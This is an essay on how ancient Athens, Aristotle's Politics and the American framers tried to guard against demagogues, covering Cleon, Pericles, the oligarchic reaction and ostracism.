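# Constitutional defenses against demagogues from Aristotle to the Federalist Papers

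## What a demagogue is, and what a constitution can do about one

A demagogue, in the usual sense, is a leader who wins power by persuading the public rather than by being fit to govern. Greek writers complained of such leaders in Athens and elsewhere. In *Politics*, his study of how constitutions work and fail, Aristotle traced most revolutions in democracies to them. More than two thousand years later, the framers of the United States Constitution shared this worry and placed smaller bodies of chosen people between the voters and some of the highest offices. It is harder to say whether any such body can distinguish a persuasive candidate from a competent one.

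### Two kinds of popular government

In Athens, citizens met in an assembly, heard speakers argue for and against each proposal, and voted on it themselves, normally by raising their hands. There were no organised parties, so a politician who wanted a war or a treaty had to persuade a large crowd, and do so again for each new proposal. In 427 BC, for example, after the city of Mytilene had revolted against Athenian rule, a politician named Cleon proposed executing the Mytileneans. The Athenians soon began to think this cruel. A second assembly heard speeches on both sides, and Cleon lost the debate (Hall, *The Boys from Cydathenaeum*, 2018).

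The Athenian assembly shared power with a Council, which set its agenda, and with courts, where large juries of citizens sat. Cammack (2013) argues in *Rethinking Athenian Democracy* that the courts, not the assembly, were the most distinctively democratic institution in Athens. But the men accused of demagoguery were mostly those who could sway the assembly.

The American republic had no such meeting. Its citizens elected representatives, who debated and legislated elsewhere. According to Ballacci's *Ancient Demagoguery and Contemporary Populism* (2025), the framers counted on a large territory and on representation to reduce direct contact between leaders and crowds, the condition in which demagogic rhetoric works best.

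Josiah Ober's *The Athenian Revolution* dates the Athenian democracy from a popular uprising in 508 BC to 322 BC, when the Macedonians ended it. Cleisthenes' early reforms gave every free adult male citizen the right to take part in the assembly, judge in the courts and hold certain offices. According to Giorgini (2024), in *The Emergence of Populism in Classical Athens*, this made the people an active force in politics for the first time, and a demagogue needs such a force to lead.

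| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 508 BC | Popular uprising at Athens; the reforms of Cleisthenes follow |
| 429 BC | Pericles, the city's leading politician, dies early in a long war with Sparta |
| 424 BC | Aristophanes ridicules Cleon in the comedy *Knights* |
| 411 and 404 BC | Oligarchs twice overthrow the democracy, each time briefly |
| About 350 BC | Aristotle writes *Politics* |
| 322 BC | Macedonia suppresses popular government at Athens |
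| 1787 | A convention in Philadelphia drafts the United States Constitution; the first *Federalist* essay appears on 27 October |
| 1788 | Enough states ratify the Constitution for it to take effect |

### A disputed word

The Greek word for "demagogue" combines *dēmos*, the people, with a verb meaning "to lead". Related words first appear in surviving literature in *Knights*, where a slave tells a sausage-seller that ignorance, rather than education and good manners, now qualifies a man to lead the people. Hall takes the word to be neutral there and the scorn to be aimed at those who now lead. Jordović (2026), in *The Golden Age of Athenian Democracy and the Origins of the Demagogue-Tyrant*, sees the hostile meaning beginning to form in a later line of the play, which lists a repulsive voice, low birth and marketplace morals among the demagogue's assets.

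Scholars still disagree about how far classical Athenians had come to contrast the good "statesman" with the bad "demagogue". The political theorist Melissa Lane argued in 2012 that they had no settled contrast of this kind. They could tell good leaders from bad ones, but they did not use the word "demagogue" to do it. On her account, which Giorgini accepts, Plato defined the true statesman as a man with knowledge of politics, Aristotle introduced the hostile use of "demagogue", and Plutarch, a Greek biographer of the Roman period, combined the two into the contrast that later readers inherited.

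The surviving Athenian speeches mostly fit her view. Tuci (2021), in *Demagogues and Demagogy in the Attic Orators*, shows that Isocrates, a fourth-century teacher of rhetoric, called Pericles a good demagogue and an excellent orator, so the word was probably not yet an insult in itself. Jordović also cites the orator Hyperides, who held that the good demagogue protects his country, and Lysias, who wrote that good demagogues do not enrich themselves at public expense. In other speeches, the word is clearly disparaging.

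Simonton (2026) disagrees, arguing in *The origin and meaning of 'demagogue'* that the fifth-century sources are uniformly negative. His evidence is a passage he thinks earlier scholars overlooked, a debate in Xenophon's history of Greece between Critias and Theramenes, two of the oligarchs who ruled Athens after its defeat in 404 BC. Simonton reads it as showing that even oligarchs reserved the word for orators whose policies hurt the elite, and did not apply it to democratic politicians whom the upper class found harmless. Giorgini had already examined the same scene, in which Critias complains that Theramenes opposed getting rid of "some demagogue", and took the term there simply to identify a popular leader.

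Part of this disagreement is about dates. Isocrates and Hyperides wrote in the fourth century, so their references to good demagogues cannot refute a claim about the fifth. They are, however, evidence against Simonton's further suggestion that later authors largely adopted the critical picture. There is little fifth-century evidence. Much of it consists of two lines of *Knights* and two passages in the historian Thucydides, and careful readers disagree about all four. Xenophon wrote his account of the debate afterwards and chose the words himself. Lane's position seems safer for the fourth century, and the question is probably still open for the fifth.

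Everyone in the dispute accepts that the word meant a leader of the common people, as distinct from the upper class, and that most of the surviving accounts come from the upper class. In a lecture summarised by ClassDem (2024), a research project on ancient democracy, Simonton discussed the names that Greek elites called popular leaders, such as dogs, ticks, monsters and madmen. He took the abuse as a sign of anxiety about class politics. In his account, demagogues mobilised ordinary citizens, mediated conflicts between classes and challenged the dominance of the rich.

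The historian Moses Finley argued that every Athenian leader had to be a demagogue to some extent, because Athens had no parties and a politician's influence depended on winning over the assembly, mainly by speaking. Ballacci, who reports the argument, notes that Greek writers called Themistocles, Pericles and Cleon demagogues alike, whatever they thought of them. Finley's argument is persuasive as a description of Athens, but it makes the neutral sense of "demagogue" useless for screening candidates, because the word then applies to every successful one.

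The word "demagogue" acquired its hostile sense in English abruptly. Until the Civil War, Hall finds, English writers used it neutrally for leaders of popular factions in ancient republics. Then in February 1649, days after the execution of Charles I, a book published in the king's name blamed "the chief Demagogues and Patrones of Tumults" for rousing the people against him. The poet John Milton, who defended the execution, protested that this was a "Goblin word" meant to frighten readers, and that the men it described were good patriots. His protest had little effect on later usage.

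By 1787 an American could use "demagogue" as a hostile term and expect to be understood. In *The Federalist 1*, Alexander Hamilton, who co-wrote the *Federalist* essays in favour of the new Constitution, answered the charge that its supporters were fond of despotic power. He wrote that dangerous ambition hides more often behind zeal for the people's rights than behind zeal for firm government. Most of the men who had overturned the liberties of republics, he continued, had begun by courting the people, "commencing Demagogues and ending Tyrants".

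Hamilton's warning does not show that most demagogues go on to destroy republics, even if most destroyers of republics began as demagogues. A constitution-maker deciding how much protection to include would want to know how often they do. Aristotle made much the same claim about the early Greek tyrants, but he observed that the popular orators of his own day seldom seized power. Hamilton was also campaigning, and his warning cast suspicion on opponents who said they were defending popular rights, although the same essay elsewhere urges readers to believe that many such opponents were honest.

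### Demagogue, tyrant and populist

A tyrant can rule without the people's agreement. Aristotle notes that tyrants rely on mercenary guards, while kings are guarded by citizens. A demagogue has only his audience, which may turn against him, as Cleon's did over Mytilene. According to Tuci, an Athenian speech attributed to Andocides, but probably written by someone else, accuses the general Alcibiades of speaking like a demagogue and acting like a tyrant. That accusation would make no sense if the two were the same. A demagogue could still become a tyrant, and Aristotle's examples include Peisistratus at Athens and Dionysius at Syracuse.

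The word "populist" is much newer than "demagogue". Members of the People's Party in the United States called themselves populists in the late nineteenth century, whereas "demagogue", as Giorgini points out, is a name that other people give. A party or a movement can be populist, while a demagogue is usually one person. Ballacci finds that populists and demagogues have much in common. Both present themselves as champions of the people against an elite, and critics accuse both of setting popular power above the law. But ancient critics of demagogues mostly objected to their character, ignorance and self-interest, while modern theorists of populism worry more about damage to pluralism and to checks on power.

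Athens also differed from modern democracies in having no parties and less of an establishment for a popular leader to run against. Ballacci argues that much modern populism reacts against representative government itself, and so against the institutions that stand between voters and decisions. Blok, in *The Challenge of Representative Government, Ancient and Modern*, likewise counts the principle of representation among the essential causes of present-day populism. If they are right, a body set up to keep demagogues out can also give populists something to campaign against.

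### Three cases

Pericles is the standard example of a popular leader who was not a demagogue in the hostile sense. Isocrates, in passages that Tuci discusses, says that Pericles left a smaller fortune than he had inherited and brought at least eight thousand talents of silver into the public treasury. In Plato's *Gorgias*, however, Socrates argues that Pericles made the Athenians idle, cowardly, talkative and greedy by introducing pay for public service, and compares him to a herdsman whose animals grow wilder in his care. Isocrates and Plato hardly disagree about the facts, but Isocrates judged Pericles by his honesty and the city's prosperity, while Plato judged him by whether the citizens had become better people.

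Cleon is the standard example on the other side, and the case against him rests largely on two men with reasons to dislike him. Thucydides, who calls him the most violent of the citizens, was the general responsible for the region when Athens lost the city of Amphipolis. The Athenians exiled him for the loss, and by one tradition he blamed Cleon for the exile. Aristophanes had a running feud with Cleon. Hall points out that the Athenians elected Cleon one of their ten generals weeks after Aristophanes' *Knights* won first prize, and that a speaker in court decades later boasted of a family connection with him. She also notes that the juror pay critics held against Cleon was Pericles' idea, and that Cleon only increased it. She compares him to Bob Crow, a British union leader whom most newspapers vilified while his union's membership grew by 40 percent.

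Her case is persuasive about the bias of the sources. But Cleon's election and lasting esteem show that he was popular, as one would expect even of a demagogue in the hostile sense. Only his results in office bear on his fitness for it, and they are mixed. In 425 BC he helped capture a Spartan force near Pylos, which greatly strengthened Athens, though Thucydides credits the skill of another general, Demosthenes. In 422 BC he retook the town of Torone. Later that year he lost a battle outside Amphipolis and died there, in flight according to Thucydides.

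Suppose, finally, that a treasurer tells every assembly it is the wisest in Greece, and that his accounts always balance. Plato would object to him because he gratifies his listeners instead of improving them. By the standard of fitness he is no demagogue, since he is a good treasurer and his compliments do no harm. But because he depends on applause, he might be afraid to announce that the money has run out. Thucydides drew a similar contrast between Pericles, who could lead the people, and Cleon, who managed them skillfully but was in the end their slave. Yet willingness to displease an audience is a poor test of whether someone is a demagogue. In the speech on Mytilene that Thucydides wrote for him, Cleon doesn't flatter the Athenians, but tells them that if they want an empire they must act like its rulers.

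### Judging before the results are in

All these verdicts depend on later events or on a historian's later interpretation of them. A filter, an institution that puts a smaller chosen body between the public and an appointment, has to judge a candidate beforehand, when most of what sets a demagogue apart is hard to see. His method is visible, but as Finley pointed out, honest leaders use it too. His motives are hidden, as Hamilton conceded about his own when he told readers that they must stay in his own breast while his arguments would be open to all.

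Reputation is more promising. According to Ballacci, Athenians relied partly on a speaker's credibility and standing to tell a true leader from a manipulator. But Aristotle, in his work on rhetoric, ranked the speaker's apparent character as the most powerful means of persuasion, so a clever candidate will work first on appearing trustworthy. Aristotle also had a narrower test, of the speech itself: an appeal to emotion is legitimate if the emotion is relevant to the matter under discussion, and manipulative if it isn't. Listeners can apply this test during the speech, but only if they stay calmer than the crowd.

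Nobody can reliably identify demagogues in advance, then, at least not by these signs. Judging whether a candidate is fit for a particular office is more manageable. In the fifth book of *Politics*, Aristotle names three qualifications for the highest offices: loyalty to the established constitution, the greatest administrative capacity, and virtue and justice of the kind that suits the form of government. Together, these make up competence in a broad sense, which excludes a brilliant administrator who means to overthrow the constitution.

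Aristotle saw that a city will often fail to find ability, loyalty and virtue in one person, and he proposed that it then consider which quality is common and which is rare. It should choose a general more for skill than for virtue, because many people are decent but few can command an army. It should choose a treasurer or steward more for virtue, because everybody has the necessary knowledge but the post calls for more than ordinary honesty. Aristotle also considered the objection that a man who is able and loyal has no need of virtue. He replied that people who know and love their own interests still neglect them for lack of self-control, and may neglect the public's interests in the same way.

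Aristotle introduces the rule with the example of a good general who is a bad man and no friend to the constitution. Choosing by military skill alone would give this man the army. Yet Aristotle put loyalty first on his list, and elsewhere in the same book he says that demagogues became tyrants in the days when they were also generals. Choosing for skill seems tolerable only if something else limits what the general can do once he is in command.

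Persuasiveness, the ability to win the support of those who choose, is not among the three qualifications. A candidate can be persuasive without being competent, or the reverse. In Thucydides' account of Pylos, for example, Demosthenes supplied the skill, but Cleon, the better talker, got the prestige. Persuasiveness is part of competence in some offices, such as that of envoy, and according to Ballacci, Athenians generally thought a leader needed eloquence, provided it came with judgment, virtue and a broad education. How often persuasiveness and competence go together among real candidates is an empirical question. But if voters chose on persuasiveness alone, and it were unrelated to competence, the winner would on average be only as competent as a candidate drawn by lot.

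### Four defenses

Ancient writers relied heavily on education, and Aristotle thought that training citizens in the spirit of their constitution did more than anything else to preserve it. The framers relied more on the design of institutions. But institutional defenses appear in both periods, and they fall into four groups.

- **Limit what a vote can decide.** Athenian speakers could not raise matters that the Council had left off the agenda, and a citizen could prosecute a proposal as contrary to law. A demagogue may still win the vote, but there is less for him to win.
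- **Remove the person.** Aristotle recommended laws to prevent anyone from gaining too much power through money or friends, with exile if they failed; Athens had ostracism, a vote to send one man away for ten years.
- **Divide or shorten office.** It is hard to do great harm in a short term, Aristotle argued, and he mentions limits of six months. Protection of this kind works even when the voters have misjudged the man.
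- **Change who chooses.** Aristotle suggested that separate tribes, and not the whole people, should elect the magistrates, and the framers gave some choices to representatives and electors. Here everything depends on whether the new choosers are better judges of competence than the public, or at least harder to charm.

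## Aristotle on how demagogues bring down democracies

Aristotle describes the harm that demagogues do in two parts of *Politics*. Book IV explains how popular speakers become so powerful in democracies that keep their assemblies but stop obeying their own laws. Book V covers democracies that fall, either to the rich or to a tyrant. Aristotle never joins the two accounts into one argument, but Book V describes what happens when speakers use the power explained in Book IV.

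### How the laws lose their authority

In most kinds of democracy, Aristotle writes, the law is supreme, the best citizens take the lead and no demagogues appear. In the most extreme kind, the multitude rules in place of the law. Demagogues bring this about by referring every question to the assembly, including those that a law or an official would otherwise settle. The assembly answers by decree, a vote on a particular matter, and its decrees come to override the laws, which are standing general rules. Anyone with a complaint against a magistrate then says that the people should judge it, and the people gladly accept, so every office loses its authority.

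The demagogue gains at each step, and he needs no office to do so. The people control everything, and he controls the people's votes.

Aristotle says both that demagogues set the people above the laws and that they spring up where the laws are not supreme. Both can be true, since a popular speaker may exploit a small lapse in the rule of law and make it worse. Neither claim explains how he gets started in a city that obeys its laws, but Book V partly does. Where the people elect the magistrates and there is no property qualification, candidates compete for popular favour until they have set the people above the laws.

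According to Maffi (2021), in *The Role of the Law in the Classification of Democratic Constitutions*, Aristotle also thought that a democracy keeps its laws best when its poorer citizens are too busy working to attend any but the necessary meetings. Public pay removes this limit. Athens paid jurors in the fifth century and began paying for attendance at the assembly in the fourth. But the effect may have been small. Dietze-Mager (2021), in *Das Konzept des sozialen Friedens und seine Widersprüche*, notes that assembly pay was three obols a day in the 390s, hardly enough to let anyone stop working. Only those who arrived first received it.

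Magistrates matter so much to Aristotle because he thought that an office, in the full sense, carries the power to deliberate, judge and, above all, give orders. According to Simonton, in *Sōphrōn Eunomia*, Athenian magistrates had lost much of this power. In many cases they held only a preliminary inquiry before a popular court gave the verdict, and a citizen who disputed a serious penalty could have a court decide. Simonton connects this loss with the democratic idea of freedom as living as one likes, which makes orders unwelcome even from a fellow citizen whose turn it is to hold office.

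The law also weakens when the people apply it themselves. Laws are general, so someone has to decide how they apply to particular cases. If the people decide, the law means whatever those present that day take it to mean, and they are judges in their own cause. Aristotle concludes that a city run entirely by decree has no constitution, and so is not properly even a democracy.

Simonton notes that Greek oligarchs could use much the same reasoning to justify their own rule. He also considers an arrangement that would satisfy this reasoning without oligarchs, in which anyone could hold office and officials' decisions could not be appealed to the people. He suspects Aristotle would have thought this unworkable, because citizens who dislike being ruled would soon take the power back. The United States Constitution later came fairly close to this arrangement. It set no property qualification for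 federal office and created no assembly of citizens that could overrule officials.

### The tyrant's flatterer

Aristotle thought that a people ruling without law behaves like a single monarch made up of many men. Its decrees are like a tyrant's edicts, and like a tyrant it oppresses the better citizens. The demagogue is to such a people what the flatterer is to a tyrant. A flatterer has no authority of his own. He is powerful because his master listens to him and can do anything, so he would have much less power if the law bound his master.

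In Book V, Aristotle writes that tyrants are fond of bad men because tyrants love flattery and nobody with the spirit of a free man will stoop to it. He supports this claim with a proverb rather than with cases. If the same is true of an assembly, unlimited popular power not only corrupts the advisers a city already has but also attracts people who are willing to flatter and deters those who are not. The more persuasive candidates would then tend to be less competent, and the winner would on average be worse than a citizen drawn by lot.

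Maffi calls the comparison of the people to a tyrant a rhetorical exaggeration, since no Greek classification of constitutions includes a collective tyranny and the demagogues of Book IV do not intend to change the constitution. The two also differ in practice. A tyrant can listen to one flatterer in private, whereas speakers in an assembly contradict one another in front of everyone, which is how Cleon lost the debate on Mytilene.

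### Oligarchic reaction and military tyranny

Aristotle thought democracy safer than oligarchy. Oligarchs may fall out among themselves as well as with the people, but the people seldom quarrel among themselves, so a democracy has only the oligarchs to fear. Demagogues worsen this conflict by prosecuting rich individuals or rousing the crowd against the rich in general, and by dividing up estates or imposing expensive public services. The notables, as translators usually call the rich and well-born of a Greek city, might otherwise have remained rivals, but they combine to set up an oligarchy because "a common danger unites even the bitterest enemies". Aristotle gives five examples of democracies that fell this way.

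| City | What the demagogues did | How the democracy fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cos | Aristotle says only that they were wicked | The notables combined against it |
| Rhodes | Paid the multitude, and withheld money owed to the rich men who had fitted out warships | These men, who also faced lawsuits, combined and overthrew it |
| Heraclea | Treated the notables unjustly and drove them out, soon after the founding of the colony | The exiles came back in a body and ended it |
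| Megara | Drove out many notables in order to confiscate their property | The exiles grew numerous, won a battle and set up an oligarchy |
| Cyme | Aristotle gives no details | A man named Thrasymachus overthrew it |

Aristotle describes these cases only briefly, and elsewhere in the same book he explains two of them differently. He says there that Megara's democracy fell because disorder and anarchy led to a defeat, and he also mentions disorder at Rhodes. Demagogues may have caused the disorder, but he does not say so. His five examples are also all democracies that fell. To judge how dangerous demagogues are, a reader would need to know how many democracies had them and survived.

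An inscribed monument from the small island of Telos gives some support to Aristotle's account. It records civil strife and a reconciliation in the decades after Alexander the Great. In *The Telos Reconciliation Dossier (IG XII.4.132)*, Simonton argues that the strife most likely grew out of the activity of demagogues in the island's democratic courts. Simonton infers this from the terms of the settlement, but the documents themselves were not shaped by a philosopher's theory.

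A popular leader who also commanded soldiers could take power for himself. According to Aristotle, most of the early tyrants were demagogues who won the people's confidence by professing hatred of the wealthy. Peisistratus led a faction at Athens against the men of the plain. Theagenes of Megara slaughtered the cattle of the rich, which he found grazing by the river on land the rich did not own. After Dionysius of Syracuse denounced Daphnaeus and the rich, the people thought him worthy of supreme power.

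Aristotle believed that this belonged mostly to the past, and gave three reasons.

- **Skill in war.** The popular leaders of early times were generals. By his own day the art of rhetoric had advanced, and the orators who led the people knew too little about war to seize power.
- **Great offices.** Cities had once put great power in the hands of individuals. A tyranny arose at Miletus from the office of *prytanis*, which had supreme authority in many important matters.
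- **The size of cities.** Early cities were small, and the people lived in the fields, busy with their work, so a chief with military talent could seize his chance. Presumably a larger population living in the city was harder to take by surprise.

A constitution can guarantee only the limits on office. Orators might learn to command armies, or generals to speak persuasively. Dionysius also fits the argument from size poorly, because he took power in one of the largest cities in the Greek world in 405 BC, about twenty years before Aristotle was born.

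### Demagogues among the few

In Book V, Aristotle describes two ways of being a demagogue within an oligarchy. One is to court the oligarchs themselves, which does not require a crowd. His examples come from the two regimes that briefly replaced the Athenian democracy. The party of Charicles won power by courting the Thirty, who ruled after the defeat of 404 BC, and the party of Phrynichus did so by courting the Four Hundred of 411 BC.

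In other oligarchies, members of the ruling class courted the people to win votes or favourable verdicts. The magistrates known as guardians at Larissa did so because the citizens elected them. Aristotle expected the same wherever a wider body chose the magistrates, as at Abydos, even if only men of substantial property or members of a political club could stand. At Heraclea on the Black Sea, men from outside the government sat in the courts, so oligarchs with lawsuits flattered the people, and the constitution changed as a result.

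These cases show a limit of filters. Candidates can still court voters when the law restricts who may stand for office, and if it restricts who may vote, they can court the smaller group that remains. A small body may judge better than a crowd, but being small does not by itself protect it from flattery.

The evidence for demagogues courting a small body comes from only two revolutionary regimes, neither of which lasted a year. Aristotle does not claim that the few are as easy to flatter as the many. Elsewhere in the book he says that when the members of a ruling class are equal and numerous, they become a kind of democracy in which demagogues are very likely to arise, which suggests that numbers make some difference. He also observes that an oligarchy whose members agree is hard to destroy from within, as at Pharsalus, where a few men governed a large city because they got along with one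 another.

### Does the argument hold?

The case against demagogues in democracies comes down to four premises.

1. Where an assembly can settle anything by decree, whoever wins its votes has power over the laws and the offices.
2. Popular leaders win and keep those votes mainly by attacking the rich.
3. The rich, when attacked, combine and overthrow the democracy if they are strong enough.
4. A popular leader who also commands soldiers can make himself a tyrant.

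If all four are true, a democracy led by demagogues is likely to end in oligarchy or, where the demagogue has an army, in tyranny. Aristotle needs to show only that this is likely. As Joyce (2024) points out in *L'instabilité et la révolution dans la cité grecque de l'antiquité*, he did not believe in historical necessity but drew general principles from cases. A single exception would not refute him, though a large one ought to count against his view.

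#### Power through decrees

In principle, the assembly of fourth-century Athens could not do whatever it liked by decree. Separate boards of lawmakers passed laws, which ranked above decrees. Maffi nevertheless finds good evidence that politicians used decrees in place of laws. The orator Demosthenes complained that laws no longer differed from decrees, and that politicians were altering tax laws by decree. He had reason to exaggerate, because he was arguing cases in court. But a decree that should have been a law remained in force unless somebody challenged it.

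Maffi also raises an objection that Aristotle does not consider. If demagogues control the assembly, they could use the regular procedure to change the laws and so escape the charge of lawlessness. Maffi uses history, not Aristotle's logic, to explain why they would prefer decrees. In 406 BC, after the sea battle at Arginusae, the Athenians condemned their generals together in a single summary trial, although the law provided for individual ones. Repealing that law first would have taken time, and the accusers' speeches would have lost much of their effect, whereas a decree could take effect while the audience was still angry.

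Aristotle's *Politics* never mentions the Athenian prosecution for unlawful decrees, although the *Constitution of the Athenians*, which he or a pupil wrote, does. This omission weakens his description as an account of Athens. Maffi suggests that such a check would have seemed useless in a city as divided as the one Aristotle imagines. The premise therefore describes a real practice in Athens, but the city's laws still counted.

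#### Attacks on the rich

Some of Aristotle's own examples fit poorly with his premise that popular leaders rise by attacking the rich. Jordović writes that Dionysius certainly used a demagogue's methods, but exploited his fellow citizens' patriotism and their fear of the advancing Carthaginians more than hatred between classes. Aristotle says in another chapter that Hipparinus, an oligarch who had wasted his fortune, installed Dionysius as tyrant. Both accounts could be partly true, but Dionysius does not owe his power simply to the poor in either one. Demagogues can evidently use a foreign enemy as well as a domestic one, so the danger is wider than Aristotle's premise suggests.

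At Athens, the popular leaders were rich themselves. The *Constitution of the Athenians* calls Cleophon, who was prominent near the end of the war with Sparta, a lyre-maker, but Dietze-Mager argues that he and Cleon owned workshops worked by slaves, and that Cleophon's father had been a general. She concludes that Aristotle objected to how such men had made their money, and that they represented the interests of the propertied. The second conclusion is too strong, since a rich man can still propose taxing other rich men. But the record after the civil war of 404–403 BC partly supports her. The *Constitution of the Athenians* praises the victorious democrats for giving up revenge, and contrasts them with democrats elsewhere, who redistributed land.

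#### The rich combine

Athenian oligarchs combined against the democracy in 411 BC, after a military disaster in Sicily, and again in 404, after total defeat by Sparta. Aristotle adds that the Four Hundred, the oligarchs of 411, deceived the people with a promise of Persian money for the war, and that Athens put down oligarchies everywhere while Sparta put down democracies. An angry upper class seems to have needed a military crisis or a foreign ally to win.

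The democracy restored in 403 BC lasted until 322 BC. *Regime Change in Early Hellenistic Athens* (Serbest, 2017) describes nearly two centuries of almost uninterrupted stability before the upheavals that followed Alexander's death, and attributes those upheavals to a combination of civil strife and foreign intervention. According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a work from Aristotle's own school, reckless, crowd-pleasing leaders followed one another without a break from Cleophon onwards. If that is right, demagogues led Athens for some eighty years without provoking a successful oligarchic revolt, which makes the city's stability harder to explain.

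One possible explanation comes from Aristotle. Ballacci stresses that he linked demagoguery to a shrinking middle class and a widening gap between rich and poor. In fourth-century Athens the gap may have narrowed. Dietze-Mager cites a count of about 700 men known to have paid for expensive public services in the fifth century, and between 1,200 and 1,500 in the fourth, when more men shared the cost of a single service. This could mean there were fewer very rich men and more moderately rich ones, although better records could also explain the higher count. Athens had also recovered economically by the second half of the fourth century. Demagogues may therefore be much less dangerous in a city that is not already close to class conflict.

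#### From popular leader to tyrant

Historians usually date Athenian democracy from the reforms of 508 BC, decades after Peisistratus became tyrant in the mid-sixth century BC, so on that dating he had no democracy to overthrow. Isocrates avoided this problem by supposing that the mythical king Theseus had introduced a moderate democracy, which lasted a thousand years until Peisistratus dissolved it. Jordović considers this an anachronism, and notes that several historians also consider it anachronistic to describe Peisistratus as a demagogue who became a tyrant.

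According to Buckley, there are few firm facts about Peisistratus's rule, but the sources broadly agree that it was popular and that he kept the city stable by conciliating the upper class. Herodotus reports that he left the offices and laws unchanged when he first took power. Lavelle, in *Fame, Money, and Power*, compares his career with those of the early democratic soldier-politicians and argues that he governed because the Athenians were willing to let him. This evidence is consistent with the premise that a popular general can become a tyrant, but it counts against the idea that he must first set the poor against the rich.

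Aristotle writes that almost all tyrants had been demagogues, but in the same chapter he lists others who had been kings, such as Pheidon of Argos, or had held high office, such as Phalaris and the tyrants of Ionia.

### Plato's model and hostile sources

Aristotle inherited the idea that demagogues become tyrants. Scholars generally credit it to Plato, who sets it out in Book 8 of the *Republic* without using the word "demagogue". In Plato's account, idle politicians take money from the rich, give some of it to the people and keep most of it. When the rich defend themselves, the politicians accuse them of plotting against the people, and the rich become real oligarchs in response. One politician becomes the people's champion and prosecutes his enemies until they try to strike back. The people then grant him a bodyguard, which he uses to make himself tyrant.

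Jordović traces the idea further back, to arguments about leadership in the time of Pericles. He finds a first sketch of it in Herodotus, whose popular leader opposes selfish and corrupt individuals, not the elite as a class. Aristophanes gives the character based on Cleon almost complete control of Athens but never calls him a tyrant, although Athenian politicians constantly accused one another of tyranny.

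Aristotle changed Plato's model in two ways. Plato saw the reaction of the rich as a stage on the way to tyranny, but Aristotle treated it as a separate way for democracy to end, and the more common one in his own time. Ballacci notes that Aristotle also tied demagoguery to the worst kind of democracy, while Plato tended to treat it as democracy's natural condition. These changes suggest that Aristotle checked the theory against cases, though he seems to have fitted Peisistratus and Dionysius to a theory he already had.

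Dietze-Mager argues more broadly that Aristotle is an unreliable witness to the democracy of his day. He drew on histories, collections of laws and accounts of many constitutions. She reports one view that the historical part of the *Constitution of the Athenians* mostly repeats the judgments of earlier historians without comment. She argues that Aristotle's conservative outlook also shows in what he selected and in what he left out, such as the city's recovery and the wealth of its popular leaders.

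Her case is strong for Athens, where other evidence survives, but harder to assess for Cos or Cyme, where very little does. Aristotle was not a propagandist for oligarchy, however. He calls democracy the most tolerable of the defective constitutions, and his chapter on how oligarchies fall is longer than the one on democracies and describes many greedy and quarrelsome oligarchs.

The reaction of the rich is the better supported of the two endings Aristotle describes. He draws on examples from several cities, the account does not depend on Plato's model, and the inscription from Telos also supports it. The popular leader's ability has little to do with this reaction. A skilful administrator who confiscated estates would alarm their owners as much as an incompetent one would, and probably more.

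## Athenian safeguards and Aristotle's remedies

Athens had checks on over-powerful leaders long before Aristotle wrote about them. Once a year, its citizens could ostracize one man, exiling him for ten years without accusing him of anything. They also examined officials before and after their terms, and could prosecute a speaker for a decree he had persuaded them to pass. Aristotle had doubts about ostracism, and most of his own remedies aim to keep such leaders from arising.

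### How ostracism worked

The Athenian official year had ten parts. In the sixth, the assembly voted by show of hands on whether to hold an ostracism, without naming or discussing a target. If most voted yes, the ostracism took place in the eighth. *Pruning of the People* (Salamanca, 2023) quotes a description by Philochorus, who wrote about Athens in the third century BC. The organisers fenced off the marketplace with boards, leaving ten entrances, and the citizens went in by tribe. Each man handed in an *ostrakon*, a piece of broken pottery with a name written on it, with the writing face down. Whoever received the most votes had ten days to leave and could not return for ten years. Nobody made a speech for or against him. He kept his property and the income from it, and regained full citizenship on his return.

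Philochorus also gives a threshold of "not less than 6000" votes, but his wording leaves open whether he means all the sherds or only those against one man. According to *Conflict, democracy and voter choice* (Tridimas, 2016), 6,000 was about a fifth of the citizens, and perhaps 3,000 came to an ordinary assembly in the fifth century. If 6,000 men had to write the same name, an ostracism required an unusually large turnout and near agreement. If 6,000 was the total, a man could be exiled on a modest share of the vote, since 2,001 sherds might be enough if the 6,000 were divided among three names.

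Salamanca and Tridimas both take 6,000 as the total number of votes required, and the University of Giessen's *The Ostraca of the Kerameikos Excavation in Athens* calls a quorum of that size probable. The sherds give this view some support, because they show that Athenians voted against more than 130 different people over the years, and votes spread so widely would seldom have given any one person 6,000.

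A plurality was enough for exile, which made ostracism more useful against demagogues than an ordinary vote. Suppose 6,000 citizens take part, of whom 3,600 admire a popular leader and 2,400 detest him. If his enemies all write his name and his admirers divide equally between two of his rivals, he goes into exile, although most of the voters wanted him to stay. His admirers could save him by voting no in the preliminary vote or by agreeing on one rival, but they would have to organise without political parties, which Athens did not have.

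### Aristides, Themistocles and Hyperbolus

Historians know of ten fairly certain ostracisms, none of them of Cleon. All ten took place between 487 and 416 BC, half of them in the 480s.

The Athenians exiled Aristides in 482 BC, during a dispute over how to use the city's silver revenue. According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, new mines had brought in a hundred talents, and some people wanted to distribute the money among the citizens. Themistocles instead had the city lend it to the hundred richest Athenians, each of whom built a warship. Aristides opposed the fleet, and his exile let the plan proceed. Two years later, the Athenians used those ships in their victory over the Persians at Salamis.

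The historian Martin Ostwald, whom Tridimas quotes, argued that only ostracism could have settled the matter in time, because the assembly could not stop a determined opponent from raising the same question again. But the vote misjudged Aristides, who had a reputation as the most upright Athenian of his day. Plutarch tells a story of one citizen who voted against him because he was tired of hearing him called "the Just". The mistake did little lasting harm, since Athens recalled Aristides before the Persian invasion of 480 BC and he took part in the war.

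Athens ostracized Themistocles around 470 BC. Archaeologists later found 190 sherds with his name on them in a well near the Acropolis. The Dickinson College Commentaries note that most came from the bases of drinking cups and that only a few people had done the writing. Cartwright, in *Ostracism*, suspects that rivals handed them out to fix the vote. Damen (2022), in *HIST 1100*, suggests instead that party workers prepared ballots for the many Athenians who found writing difficult, then threw the surplus down the well.

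Both accounts describe an organised campaign, and neither shows that anyone voted against his will. Themistocles also had plenty of enemies who needed no prompting. Sickinger (2017) lists 277 sherds excavated more recently, most of them from the 480s. Of these, 65 name Themistocles, and only Xanthippus, the father of Pericles, is named on more. Athenians had therefore been trying to exile Themistocles for at least ten years before they succeeded. But the sherds from the well suggest that a small group with prepared ballots had an advantage, because it could concentrate its votes while everyone else's were scattered.

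Athens owed its fleet to Themistocles, so it lost an able leader when it exiled him. An Athenian court later convicted him of treason, and he died in the Persian empire. His opponents could take this as proof that they had judged him correctly, but he might never have gone to Persia if the Athenians had let him stay.

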